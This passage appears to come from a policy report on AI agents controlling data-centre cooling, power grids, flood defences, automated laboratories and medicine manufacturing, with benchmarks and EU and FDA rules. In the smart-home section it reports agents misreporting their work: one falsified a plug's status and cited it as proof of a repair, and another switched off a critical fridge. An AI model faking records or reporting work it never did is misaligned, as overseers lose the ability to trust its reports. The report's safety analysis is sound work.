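Here μ is the average prediction for a reading, σ measures how much the networks disagree, u is the limit and α sets the degree of caution. If the limit is 8 °C and α is 1, a prediction of 7.6 °C passes when σ is 0.3 °C but fails when σ is 0.6 °C. The controller usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, though it sometimes tried a less familiar one to gather data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the system returned control to the existing rules when no available action was safe.

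Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they struggled to write down every limit beforehand. The final list had 59 limits on settings and 24 on sensor readings, and at times the limits on settings left no permitted action. The controller met the limits on readings most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Engineers who write a plan checker for an LLM agent also face the problem of listing every limit, because the checker can only enforce rules that somebody has thought of.

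Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the operator of a Chinese data centre expanded a controller's authority in steps, from four of the eleven air-cooling units in a server room to six and then to all eleven. Over 2,000 hours in two rooms, the controller cut the ratio of the units' energy use to the servers' by 14% to 21% without breaching any safety or operating limit. Much of the saving came from running the fans more slowly. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower cuts its power use by about 27%.

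The controller also opened the cold-water valves slightly further, which increases the load on the chillers elsewhere in the building. Zhan and colleagues expect the extra energy to be marginal, but their measure leaves it out, so the saving for the whole cooling system is probably somewhat smaller than measured. They also compared the controllers on different days or weeks rather than alternating them daily. On a test rig with 22 servers, some other learned controllers used less energy but let the air in front of the servers get too warm. Judging controllers by energy use alone could therefore favour the least safe one.

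Developers disagree about how to train such a controller. Meta's engineers trained theirs in a simulator because learning on live equipment could overheat it (*simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024). Zhan and colleagues trained theirs on past operating data because they consider accurate simulators too hard to build. Few field results exist for either method, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

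LLMs have a much shorter record in this role. The review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) describes a trial of about seven and a half weeks in a real office with 30 workers. An LLM that used sensors and the workers' feedback cut energy use by 47.9%, far more than the other controllers did, but a single small office is weak evidence for buildings in general. Many of the review's other examples ran only in simulation.

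### Restoring power after a fault

After a fault, protective equipment disconnects the damaged section of a line, and customers beyond it may lose power even though their own section is undamaged. Operators can often reconnect them by closing a switch to a neighbouring line, if that line can carry the extra load.

Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, tested five open models on 800 simulated cases of this kind. The agents received voltage readings, customer calls and fault indicators, some of them wrong or missing, and could operate up to four switches. The researchers scored each run by its regret,

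R = (C − C*) / (C₀ − C*),

where C is the cost of the outage under the agent, C* is the cost under the best plan found, and C₀ is the cost of doing nothing. A score of 0 therefore matches the best plan, and 1 is no better than leaving people without power.

Every model matched the best plan in at least half of its runs, and average regret was between 0.08 and 0.15. But in the worst 5% of runs, regret was at least 0.81 for the best model and 1 for two of the others. An operator who watched an agent handle a few typical faults could easily miss these bad runs.

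A checker blocked 15,706 switching actions. The researchers replayed these actions without the checker and found that 96.4% would have broken a physical limit. Slightly more than half would have overloaded equipment. As in the process-plant experiments, the checker knew the exact state of the simulation, so a checker in real use would probably miss some harmful actions. With noisy reports, the best model's regret (lower is better) was 0.089, compared with 0.054 for an idealised version of conventional restoration software. The models had only 3 to 24 billion parameters, and the strongest models of 2026 would probably do better.

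Tests like these also use small grids. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses overloads and voltage problems, tries a repair in a simulator and checks the result. It was tested on 39 cases from grids with 14, 30 and 57 connection points. National grids have thousands, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the agent would work in a real control room.

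*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes a more cautious design for transmission control rooms. The LLM chooses tools from a fixed list and explains the results, while ordinary software does all the calculations. An operator must approve any action that would change the system or send a notification. Operator approval would have stopped the dangerous switching in *FLARE* only if the operator had recognised the danger, so the design still needs a physical check before the operator is asked to approve an action.

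### Trading and shifting demand

Trading software already places bids on short-term power markets without a person approving each one. Households can take part indirectly by charging a car or heating water when power is cheap. *B2G-Agent* (2026) offers 200 tasks for testing LLM agents that connect buildings with the grid. The tasks include cutting peak demand, relieving overloaded lines and bidding in a simplified market.

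A home agent needs authority to act alone because it may have to adjust a water heater at night, when most residents are asleep and can't approve the change. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, gave nine models this authority in a simulated home. The agents had to charge the car before a power cut, ration its battery during the cut, and return every device to its earlier state afterwards. The share of faults they fixed ranged from 20% for GPT-5 nano to 96% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

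Some of the failures were unsafe. One agent switched off a fridge that the system had labelled critical. Another, running on GPT-5 mini, couldn't reconnect a television plug, so it sent a message that marked the plug as online and later cited that status as proof of the repair. Joo and Kim's agents also reported things that hadn't happened, but they left the plant's own data intact, whereas this agent falsified data that other software reads. A log can expose a false report only if the agent can't write to the log.

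The researchers then used software to rewrite the agents' instructions. The new instructions helped most agents keep more charge in the car but often made them worse at powering critical devices. With Qwen3.8-27B, the average battery charge left after the cut rose from 20% to 28%, while the share of critical demand it met fell from 84% to 62%. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of faults fixed dropped from 37% to 4%. Agents therefore need to be tested again even if only the wording of their instructions changes.

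### Maintenance and planning

When a task allows days or years, an agent can prepare work for people to check. In maintenance, it might detect that a transformer is running hotter than usual and draft a work order. The European Commission's *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that existing AI applications of all kinds, not only agents, could save €95 billion a year worldwide in power plant operation and maintenance by 2035.

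Planners need to know which combinations of failures a grid could not withstand. A grid with 46 lines and transformers has 1,035 possible pairs of failures, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million, so planners have to choose which ones to simulate.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents could find the 20 worst of 1,035 possible double failures in a power grid when they could simulate only 80. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst cases on average, though its results varied widely between versions of the grid. A simple script that started with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%. Qwen3.5 found 8%, no better than picking at random. Command-R simulated 13% of the worst cases but usually failed to submit its report, so only 2% counted. The agents could also have adjusted power stations to reduce the danger, but none tried. For now, a planner would do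 better to run the script and use an agent to explain the results.

An agent can also overlook the most serious cases. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), four LLM agents performed their planning tasks well overall, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the failures that left no workable way to run the grid, which often mean a potential blackout. The agents had put cost ahead of feasibility because the prompt mentioned cost first.

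### Many agents acting alike

Household agents can sharply raise electricity demand when many act together, even though each controls so little power that its mistakes seem harmless outside the house. If 500,000 agents receive the same price signal at 2:00 and each starts a 2 kW load, they add 1 GW of demand at once, about as much as a large power station produces.

Engineers design the continental European grid to withstand a sudden loss of 3 GW. The hypothetical 1 GW surge would use a third of that margin, and a similar surge from 1.5 million homes would use all of it. The first reserves deliver their full 3 GW when the frequency has moved by 0.2 Hz, so the 1 GW surge would shift it by roughly 0.07 Hz. The grid would survive this on an ordinary night, but the same reserves also have to cover accidents. If two large power stations with a combined output of 2.5 GW failed during the surge,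 the total would be 3.5 GW, more than the grid is designed to withstand.

Local equipment could fail much sooner. If 200 of the homes share a street transformer that can carry 400 kW, the load their agents control would use all of its capacity, leaving none for lighting or other uses.

Grids normally cope with millions of appliances because people use them at different times. If each of N homes has a demand that varies by σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two homes, the total varies by

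σ √( N [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ).

The demand of a home that is equally likely to draw 2 kW or nothing has a standard deviation of 1 kW. For 500,000 such homes, the standard deviation of total demand is 0.7 MW if they are independent, 50 MW if the correlation between any two homes is 0.01, and 500 MW if they are perfectly correlated. A small tendency for homes to draw power at the same time therefore matters far more than the size of any one load.

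A shared price is the most obvious reason agents might act alike, but they could also share a model, a supplier's update or a sentence in their instructions. In Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's experiment, the rewritten instructions pushed six of the nine models in the same direction, towards saving the car's battery rather than supplying critical devices. The grid-planning agents also all followed the order of words in their prompt. Buying agents from several companies may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

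A plan checker in each home would not catch the problem, since turning on one water heater is safe. The limit has to apply to the whole group. Suppliers could give each agent a random delay, so that the 1 GW arrives over 15 minutes at about 67 MW a minute, or grid operators could cap how fast the combined load of all the devices one supplier controls may change. Chargers could also follow a fixed rule to pause when the grid frequency drops, even if this overrides the agent. Updates should go to a few thousand homes before the rest.

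### The EU roadmap for AI in energy

The amount of power that software can shift is set to grow. In its June 2026 roadmap, the European Commission estimates that digital tools could make about 230 GW of demand, storage and other resources flexible by 2030. If 1.3% of that responded to the same signal within seconds, the sudden change would be about 3 GW, the most the grid can withstand.

The roadmap promises around €75 million from Horizon Europe for AI in energy in 2026 and 2027. It includes calls worth €30 million and €20 million for AI models that help run and plan grids. The Commission expects to test the first versions in early 2027 and have operational models by the end of that year. The models' uses include forecasting, managing congestion and detecting faults. The plan for them doesn't mention agents or specify whether a model may operate equipment.

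The Apply AI Strategy promised a community of practice to build trust in AI for critical energy operations. The Commission launched this community with the roadmap, and it will develop the grid models. A separate "European AI energy safety transformation group" will be mainly responsible for safety. It is meant to work on human oversight, monitor high-risk uses, help members learn from one another's incidents and keep AI from creating systemic risks, which could well include agents that act alike. The Commission gives no starting date for the group, and if it starts after the first models are in use, it would miss their early failures.

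### What climate models and digital twins produce

An Earth-system model simulates the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land, and how they affect one another. It divides the planet into cells and calculates how conditions in each change from one moment to the next. For a weather forecast, scientists start the model from today's observations. For a climate projection, they specify future greenhouse gas emissions and look at the statistics, such as how often a river basin will get 100 mm of rain in a day in the 2040s.

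Small errors in the starting conditions of a weather forecast grow, so forecasters run a model many times, varying those conditions slightly. If 15 of 50 runs produce a flood, the estimated probability is 30%. Newer models learn from decades of past weather and produce a forecast much faster than older ones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has used one operationally since 2025. Such models may be less reliable for extreme weather that is rare in their training data.

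Destination Earth, the EU's programme for a digital twin of the planet, combines these methods. The forecasting centre runs it with the European Space Agency and the satellite agency EUMETSAT. One twin simulates extreme weather a few days ahead, and another simulates the climate over the coming decades, both in cells a few kilometres across. A local twin, like those planned in the Apply AI Strategy, adds drains, roads, buildings and the height of the ground. It can turn a forecast of 120 mm of rain into a map showing which streets would flood and whether ambulances could still reach the hospital.

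An agent could use these models, which take no actions themselves, in several ways. The simplest is to run scenarios. If a mayor asks what a higher flood wall would change, the agent sets up the simulations and summarises the results. A mistake could lead to a badly placed wall, but engineers have months to find the mistake.

A flood warning takes effect within minutes and cannot be fully withdrawn. A missed warning can lead to deaths, and after repeated false alarms people learn to stay at home when they are warned. The control-room design that requires a person to approve notifications would also suit flood warnings, provided someone is on duty at night.

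An agent with the most authority would open a dam's gates or send pumps and relief supplies. Water authorities already operate some reservoirs and canals using forecasts and model predictive control, so an LLM agent would have to improve on methods whose limits engineers can state exactly.

### Forecast errors and action errors

Suppose a reservoir lies above a town and heavy rain may arrive tomorrow. Releasing water now would make room for the rain but waste €200,000 worth of water. A flood that the release would have prevented would cost €2 million. If C is the cost of acting, L the loss it prevents and p the probability of a flood, releasing the water pays off on average when

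p > C / L,

which here means above 10%.

If the model gives a 5% probability of flooding when the true figure is 30%, an agent that follows the rule will keep the water and the town may flood. This is a forecast error, and the remedy is better data or a better model. If the model correctly gives 30% but the agent keeps the water because a flood is unlikely, the error is in the action. Releasing the water so fast that it floods a campsite downstream would also be an action error, and a perfect forecast would not prevent it.

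A single outcome isn't enough to show whether an error was in the forecast or in the agent's decision. If the forecast gave a 30% chance of a flood and no flood came, both the forecast and the decision to release the water may have been right. Forecasters test their probabilities over many cases, by checking that floods follow about 30% of the forecasts that gave a 30% chance. To test the agent, engineers would give it recorded forecasts and compare its choices with the best ones available on the same information.

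In a related comparison, Subrahmanyam and Choudhary gave the agents on their simulated power lines the true state of the network instead of incomplete reports. Average regret fell by at most 0.033, and it rose for two of the five models. Most of the loss therefore came from the agents' decisions rather than from poor information. If flood agents behave similarly, money spent on improving the forecast would do little for the town until the agent makes better use of the forecasts it already has.

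## How agents are used in developing and making medicines

A new medicine usually takes more than ten years to get from an idea to a pharmacy, so people have many chances to catch an agent's mistake during development. They have far fewer in the factory, and the patient has almost none, because nobody can tell by looking at a tablet whether it contains the right dose.

| Stage | What an agent can do | A possible mistake | What stands between the mistake and a patient |
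|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, the molecule in the body that a drug should act on | Search papers and genetic data | Picks a protein that plays no part in the disease | Laboratory and animal tests, then trials |
| Designing a drug molecule | Propose structures and ways to make them | Overlooks damage to the liver | Toxicity tests, then small first doses |
| Running experiments | Plan runs, instruct robots, interpret results | Takes noise for an improvement | Repeat experiments |
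| Clinical trials | Match patients to trials, draft protocols, sort data | Suggests a patient whose kidneys can't cope with the drug | Trial doctors, ethics committees and the regulator |
| Manufacturing | Draft procedures, suggest settings, classify faults | Puts a wrong limit in a production record | Quality staff and the person who releases the batch |
| Monitoring side effects | Sort reports, search the literature | Files a serious reaction as a minor one | A human reviewer, if one reads the report |

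These checks are much better at stopping bad drugs than at recovering good ones that were wrongly rejected. Laboratory tests will probably expose a useless molecule that an agent proposes, but nobody tests the molecules it discards, so nobody finds out if one of them would have worked.

### The cycle of a self-running laboratory

A self-running laboratory, the kind the EU's RAISE call will fund, repeats a cycle of experiments with little human help. For example, chemists might use one to increase the yield of the last reaction in making a drug if their best recipe turns 70% of the starting material into product.

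The agent first reads published work on similar reactions and hypothesizes that the product breaks down in the current solvent. It then writes a protocol to test this, for example with 96 small vials, one for each combination of four solvents, six temperatures and four amounts of catalyst.

Ordinary software turns the protocol into robot commands. It should also check that the chemicals are in stock, that the volumes fit the vials and that no temperature exceeds the solvent's limit. A robot then dispenses the liquids and heats the vials, and an instrument measures how much product each one contains.

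The agent, or a statistical program that it calls, uses the 96 results to choose the next round. A common rule is to pick the recipe x with the highest expected improvement,

EI(x) = E[ max(0, f(x) − f_best) ],

where f(x) is the yield of the recipe, which is still uncertain, and f_best is the best yield so far. If recipe A will almost certainly yield 71%, its expected improvement is 1 point. If recipe B is equally likely to yield 60% or 78%, its average is only 69%, but its expected improvement is 4 points, because a bad result costs no more than a vial. The program therefore tries B. The same rule would be reckless in a factory, where a bad result costs a batch.

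### Three experiments from 2025 and 2026

The largest published run of this kind came from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and had it look for cheaper ways to make proteins in a mixture extracted from cells rather than in living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The cost fell by about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. Software rejected any design the robots couldn't carry out, while people prepared and loaded the reagents and improved the protocols. The companies measured the saving on one fluorescent test protein, so it may not carry over to a protein used as a drug.

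OpenAI had run a smaller experiment with the start-up Red Queen Bio in December 2025. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA in bacteria, and the best combination made the procedure 79 times as efficient. The model got no scientific advice from people between rounds, but scientists did the lab work.

In May 2025, the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse described Robin, a group of agents that searched for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, chose drugs to test, analysed the results and proposed a follow-up experiment. It selected ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Here too, people carried out the experiments. The evidence comes from cells in a dish, so a trial would have to show whether the drug helps patients.

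Agents did most of the planning in all three experiments, but only Ginkgo's laboratory also automated most of the physical work. This matters for safety because a scientist holding a flask may notice that it is getting hot or that the liquid has turned cloudy, while a robot can detect such changes only if it has been given sensors for them.

### Results that look sound but don't repeat

A laboratory that tests thousands of recipes will find some that look good by luck. If 1,000 recipes all truly yield 70%, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest measured yield will be about 76.5%. An agent that reports this as a discovery is reporting a real measurement that was high by chance. The laboratory can correct for this with little extra work by making the top recipe again several times and using only the new measurements.

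Repeating an experiment doesn't help if the error is systematic. Liquid evaporates faster from the outer wells of a plate, for instance, so a recipe that the robot always puts in a corner will always look more concentrated. The software should shuffle the positions between rounds, and somebody should repeat important results on other equipment.

Automated labs can also misinterpret correct measurements. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their A-Lab, a self-running laboratory for inorganic materials, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that none of the materials was new. The automated analysis had often mistaken known compounds, whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted, for new ones. If the robots' work was repeatable, a second run would have given the same wrong answer.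 Finding the error took specialists with access to the raw data.

As with Joo and Kim's agents, a laboratory agent's own account can't replace that data, because it may describe a control experiment that never took place. The instruments should save their readings where the agent can't edit them.

### Hazardous reactions and the screening of orders

Some accidents can happen without anyone intending harm. A reaction that gently warms a 10-millilitre vial can run out of control in a 10-litre vessel. If the vessel has the same shape, it holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times the wall area, so each millilitre has a tenth of the cooling surface. An agent that only has results from small vials has no data on this. The plan checker should therefore enforce the limit on batch size, and a chemist should approve any increase.

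Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models on laboratory safety in LabSafety Bench, published in January 2026, and none correctly answered more than 70% of the questions on identifying hazards. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, but a laboratory still shouldn't rely on the model to identify hazards. A fixed list of chemicals that must never be mixed, including in the waste bottle, works whatever the agent has planned.

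Deliberate misuse is harder to stop from inside a laboratory, because whoever controls it can also remove its checks. Suppliers provide an outside check, since many companies that make synthetic DNA compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and ask unfamiliar customers how they plan to use the material. If an agent places the orders, a named person still has to answer those questions. Laboratories that run experiments for remote customers need to screen those experiments in a similar way.

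A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that some of the screening software had missed AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins, and that an update caught most but not all of them. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act includes an article on biosecurity, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of European medicines regulators. The Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the act at the time.

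### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Rentosertib is one of the clearest tests so far of a drug that AI helped to create from the start. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used software to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and a generative model to help design the molecule. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with the placebo.

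These groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the ranges of uncertainty around the two averages overlap. The trial mainly tested safety, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial but doesn't yet show that the drug works.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has gone further. Takeda reported in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two large phase 3 trials, the last stage before a company asks for approval. Whether it counts as designed by AI depends on how that term is defined, because the companies that discovered it relied heavily on physics simulations of how molecules bind, together with machine learning and a lot of ordinary chemistry.

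Other candidates have failed. Recursion's AI-supported screening had identified an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for a disease of the blood vessels in the brain. The company dropped it in May 2025 after longer treatment didn't confirm the early signs of benefit.

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in clinical trials. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate for the industry. In phase 2, which first tests whether a drug helps patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average. With so few trials, the true phase 2 rate could be from 12% to 74%. The figures fit the idea that AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates but no better than people at choosing what to treat. The EU's drug discovery challenge will face the same difficulty, since nobody fully understands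 what causes Alzheimer's disease.

Most of these drugs came from specialised design software rather than LLM agents, which are too new to have taken a drug through trials. The drugs still had to meet the usual standard of proof. Patients in the rentosertib trial had the same protections as in any other trial: a reviewed protocol, doctors who could stop the treatment, and a comparison with a placebo.

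EMA (2026) told industry in June that European regulators are preparing a concept paper for guidance on AI in clinical development, including trials, and hope to complete the guidance in 2027.

### Validation, records and batch release

Once regulators approve a medicine, the company has to make it the same way every time under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding quality rules. Testing the finished product isn't enough. If 1% of the tablets in a batch contain the wrong dose and the laboratory tests 20, the chance that all 20 are fine is

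0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

Testing every tablet would leave none to sell, since most tests destroy the sample.

Manufacturers therefore have to validate the process, which means showing beforehand that it reliably produces a good product under defined conditions. They commonly make at least three successful batches in a row, then keep monitoring the process. If they later change the equipment, settings or software, they may have to repeat part of this work. An agent that finds a slightly better temperature therefore can't start using it right away unless the validated range already includes it.

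Every batch also needs a record of what went into it, who did what and when, and what the instruments measured. If patients fall ill, investigators use the record to find the cause and to identify which other packs to recall. An agent that fills in a missing reading with a plausible value has falsified the record, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets.

In the EU, a Qualified Person, an expert whose training and duties are set by law, must certify each batch of a medicine before the company can sell it. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, left the EU's text on this role out of its own guide in 2016 because it considered the text too specific to the EU, but added it later, according to *Revision of the PIC/S GMP Guide*. In the United States, the manufacturer's quality unit decides whether to release each batch.

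*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to a small Michigan maker of homeopathic products. The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, and had failed to review these documents properly. It had also sold products without validating the production process. When inspectors pointed this out, the owner replied that the agent had never said validation was necessary.

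Besides the problem with the agent, inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company hadn't tested its products for harmful microbes. A competent quality unit would have caught the omission quickly. But the products were already on sale, and some were still within their expiry dates when the FDA wrote to the company in April 2026. The company had stopped production by then, but if it starts again, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear everything an agent produces for GMP work.

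### The kinds of model allowed under draft Annex 22

European regulators published a draft of the EU's first good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules specifically for AI in July 2025. The six-page draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers models that learned from data and have critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

For critical uses, the draft allows only models that are static, meaning they don't change while in use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input.

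| Kind of model | Example | Critical uses | Non-critical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static and deterministic | A frozen network that looks for cracks in vials | Allowed after testing | Allowed |
| Keeps learning in use | A controller that retrains itself on every batch | Should not be used | Not covered |
| May answer differently each time | A model that samples its predictions at random | Should not be used | Not covered |
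| Generative AI, including LLMs | An agent that investigates faults | Should not be used | Allowed if qualified staff ensure the output is suitable |

If engineers test a frozen network on 10,000 vials, the results will still apply to the network that inspects vials next month, whereas a network that keeps learning will have changed since the test. A frozen model can still give different answers for the same vial, and engineers would then have to test each vial many times to learn how often the model goes wrong.

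A deterministic network can still be inaccurate. If it misses a certain kind of crack, it will miss it every time. A supplier also could not get an LLM accepted by freezing it and switching off its randomness, because the drafters rule out LLMs by name.

*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that the draft European rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) don't mention AI agents, but that their definitions would still cover most agents. An agent built on an LLM counts as generative AI, so under the draft it couldn't set the temperature of a critical process step or decide whether a batch passes.

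Models that do qualify must pass detailed tests. Under the draft, an expert in the process sets the pass mark before testing begins, and the mark must at least match the performance of whatever the model replaces. If human inspectors find 92% of cracked vials, a model that replaces them must find at least 92%. People who developed the model must not have seen the test data. The system should record which features led to each decision, so that reviewers can tell whether the model is responding to a crack or to a reflection. The company should consider having the model answer "undecided" when its confidence is very low. After testing, the company must watch for changes in the incoming data and decide whether each change to the model or the process requires a new test.

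PIC/S also lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company then has to train and monitor that person as it would for any other manual task, and may have to check every output.

That exchange can fail even if the reviewers are careful. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that proposed how serious each production fault was. Quality staff approved the proposals one by one, and each looked reasonable. Only when somebody compared a few months of ratings did staff see that the tool had rated every fault at one site as medium or low, although some should have been high. The site did packaging, but the tool's training data came from a plant that made sterile products, and it gave lower ratings when it didn't find words such as "sterile". The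 company now requires an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

### Industry's objections and the regulators' replies

The draft was still not final in November 2026. According to EMA (2026), the consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. In February 2026, EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of the year, but by June it had moved publication to early 2027. Drapeau reports that, under their work plan, the inspectors are due to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026.

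The main dispute is over the exclusion of LLMs. In *European GMP Regulations*, Paris (2026) reports from an industry conference that many commenters thought regulators shouldn't prohibit a technology outright. They preferred rules based on what a model does, how much harm it could cause and which controls surround it. At the February meeting, industry associations asked EMA to allow LLMs even in critical uses if a robust risk management framework supports them.

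Drapeau observes that factory workers, like LLMs, give different answers on different days, and that GMP handles this through training, procedures and named responsibility instead of requiring workers to be deterministic. The comparison is fair up to a point. Inspectors trained in different plants tend to make different mistakes, so one may catch what another missed, but a company that uses the same LLM at twenty sites may get the same mistake at all of them.

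Industry has a better case when it limits what the agent can affect. Developers often establish a range of conditions within which a process always gives a good product. If a cell culture works equally well anywhere between 36.5 and 37.5 °C, and a validated plan checker blocks any temperature outside that range, the agent's changing temperature choices can't spoil the batch. As on the example reactor, the guarantee would come from the deterministic checker. This works for one setpoint with a well-understood range, but not for an agent that investigates why a batch failed, because no range of numbers separates a right explanation from a wrong one.

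Drapeau also explains why LLMs would struggle to meet the draft's tests even if regulators lifted the exclusion. A manufacturer can't prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. An LLM's explanation of its own answer is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. The probability an LLM assigns to the next word doesn't measure whether a statement is true. A supplier may also update a model on its own servers without the manufacturer noticing. Drapeau adds that many companies couldn't set the required pass mark for any model, because few have measured the error rate of the people it would replace.

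Regulators have moved somewhat closer to industry's position. In February they took no position and warned that they might not be able to write very detailed rules, because so much depends on context. In an interview published in May (O'Connell 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of GMP inspectors, said the drafters would decide whether the text could focus on a model's effect on quality and patients instead of on whether it is deterministic. Many comments also asked for a section on training data and bias. Cuddy replied that existing GMP principles cover much of this, but that models that change over time complicate it.

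The drafters then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions they sent to experts, which are quite sceptical. They asked how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain invented data, what evidence would prove it, and how a guardrail stays effective when the underlying model changes. They also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. A final text could well permit LLMs for some critical tasks and keep a shorter list of prohibited ones.

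PIC/S is preparing for more of these questions. A news item alongside Pütz's *AI in the GMP Environment* reports that the PIC/S committee supported setting up a circle of AI experts in November 2026.

### The joint principles and the US framework

In January 2026, the European and American regulators, EMA and the FDA, jointly published *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*, which sets out ten general principles for AI that produces or analyses evidence about a medicine. The principles are human-centred design, checks in proportion to the risk, adherence to existing standards, a clearly defined use, expertise in both AI and the subject, traceable data, sound model development, testing, monitoring over the model's whole life, and plain information for users and patients.

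The principle on testing is the most useful for agents because it covers the complete system, including how people work with the AI. To meet it, Bhandari's client would have had to test the tool and its reviewers together at the packaging site. But the principles contain no thresholds or required tests, so a company could claim to follow all ten without doing much. Potter reports in *Innovating Regulation* that Cuddy told the same conference that draft Annex 22 is broadly consistent with the principles.

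The FDA had already proposed its own method in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), non-binding draft guidance for AI that produces information on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance applies to any type of model, and a company has to show in seven steps that its model is credible for one particular purpose. For a camera system that measures how full each vial is, the steps would be roughly as follows.

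1. Define the question. Does each vial contain the right volume?
2. Define what the model will do. It measures every vial, and a laboratory also weighs a sample from each batch.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision rests on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. An underfilled vial could harm a patient, but the weighing reduces the reliance on the camera.
4. Plan how to show that the model is good enough.
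5. Carry out the plan.
6. Write down the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the company could weigh more vials, improve the model or give it a smaller role.

If the company stopped weighing vials, it would need much stronger evidence for the same camera. The US method is therefore more flexible than the European draft and would let a company argue for using an LLM. It also leaves more to judgement, since the company proposes the evidence and the FDA decides whether it is enough.

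The guidance doesn't apply to drug discovery, or to internal tasks such as drafting documents, as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Leaving out discovery is reasonable because later tests can catch a bad molecule before it reaches patients. The exception for drafting is narrow. The Michigan company also used agents to draft documents, but those documents determined how it made its products, so they could affect drug quality. In mid-2026, the FDA still listed the January 2025 guidance on its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

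### Monitoring side effects

A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Regulators and companies therefore keep collecting reports from doctors and patients after a medicine goes on sale. There are far too many reports for experts to read each one closely, which makes this an attractive use of AI. At the February meeting, EMA listed uses that European regulators are exploring, including searching the literature for individual cases, sorting serious reports, extracting data from them and looking for drug reactions in health records. A regulators' group is also studying LLMs with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects.

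One standard way to find a problem is the proportional reporting ratio,

PRR = (share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction) / (the same share for all other drugs).

If liver injury appears in 20 of a drug's 1,000 reports (2%) and in 0.5% of reports for other drugs, the ratio is 4. Experts often look more closely when the ratio is 2 or higher. If an agent sorts the reports first and misfiles 12 of the 20 as stomach upsets because patients described nausea and tiredness, the share falls to 0.8% and the ratio to 1.6, so the warning disappears. Those 12 reports never reach human reviewers as liver injuries, so the reviewers have made no mistake.

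In the factory, a wrong output may ruin a batch, but somebody will examine that batch. When an agent classes a serious report about a drug as minor, the mistake can go unnoticed while patients keep taking the drug. A company could guard against this by having experts read a random sample of the reports the agent classed as minor, since checking only those it flagged as serious would never uncover the problem.

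Regulators will publish their guidance on the subject as questions and answers, which they can extend as new cases come up. In early responses to a survey, regulators and companies put human oversight first among the topics to cover. The Apply AI Strategy set a target of the last quarter of 2026 for this guidance, but as of June, EMA planned to open the public consultation on a draft only in the second quarter of 2027.

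## How much testing would show that an agent is reliable enough

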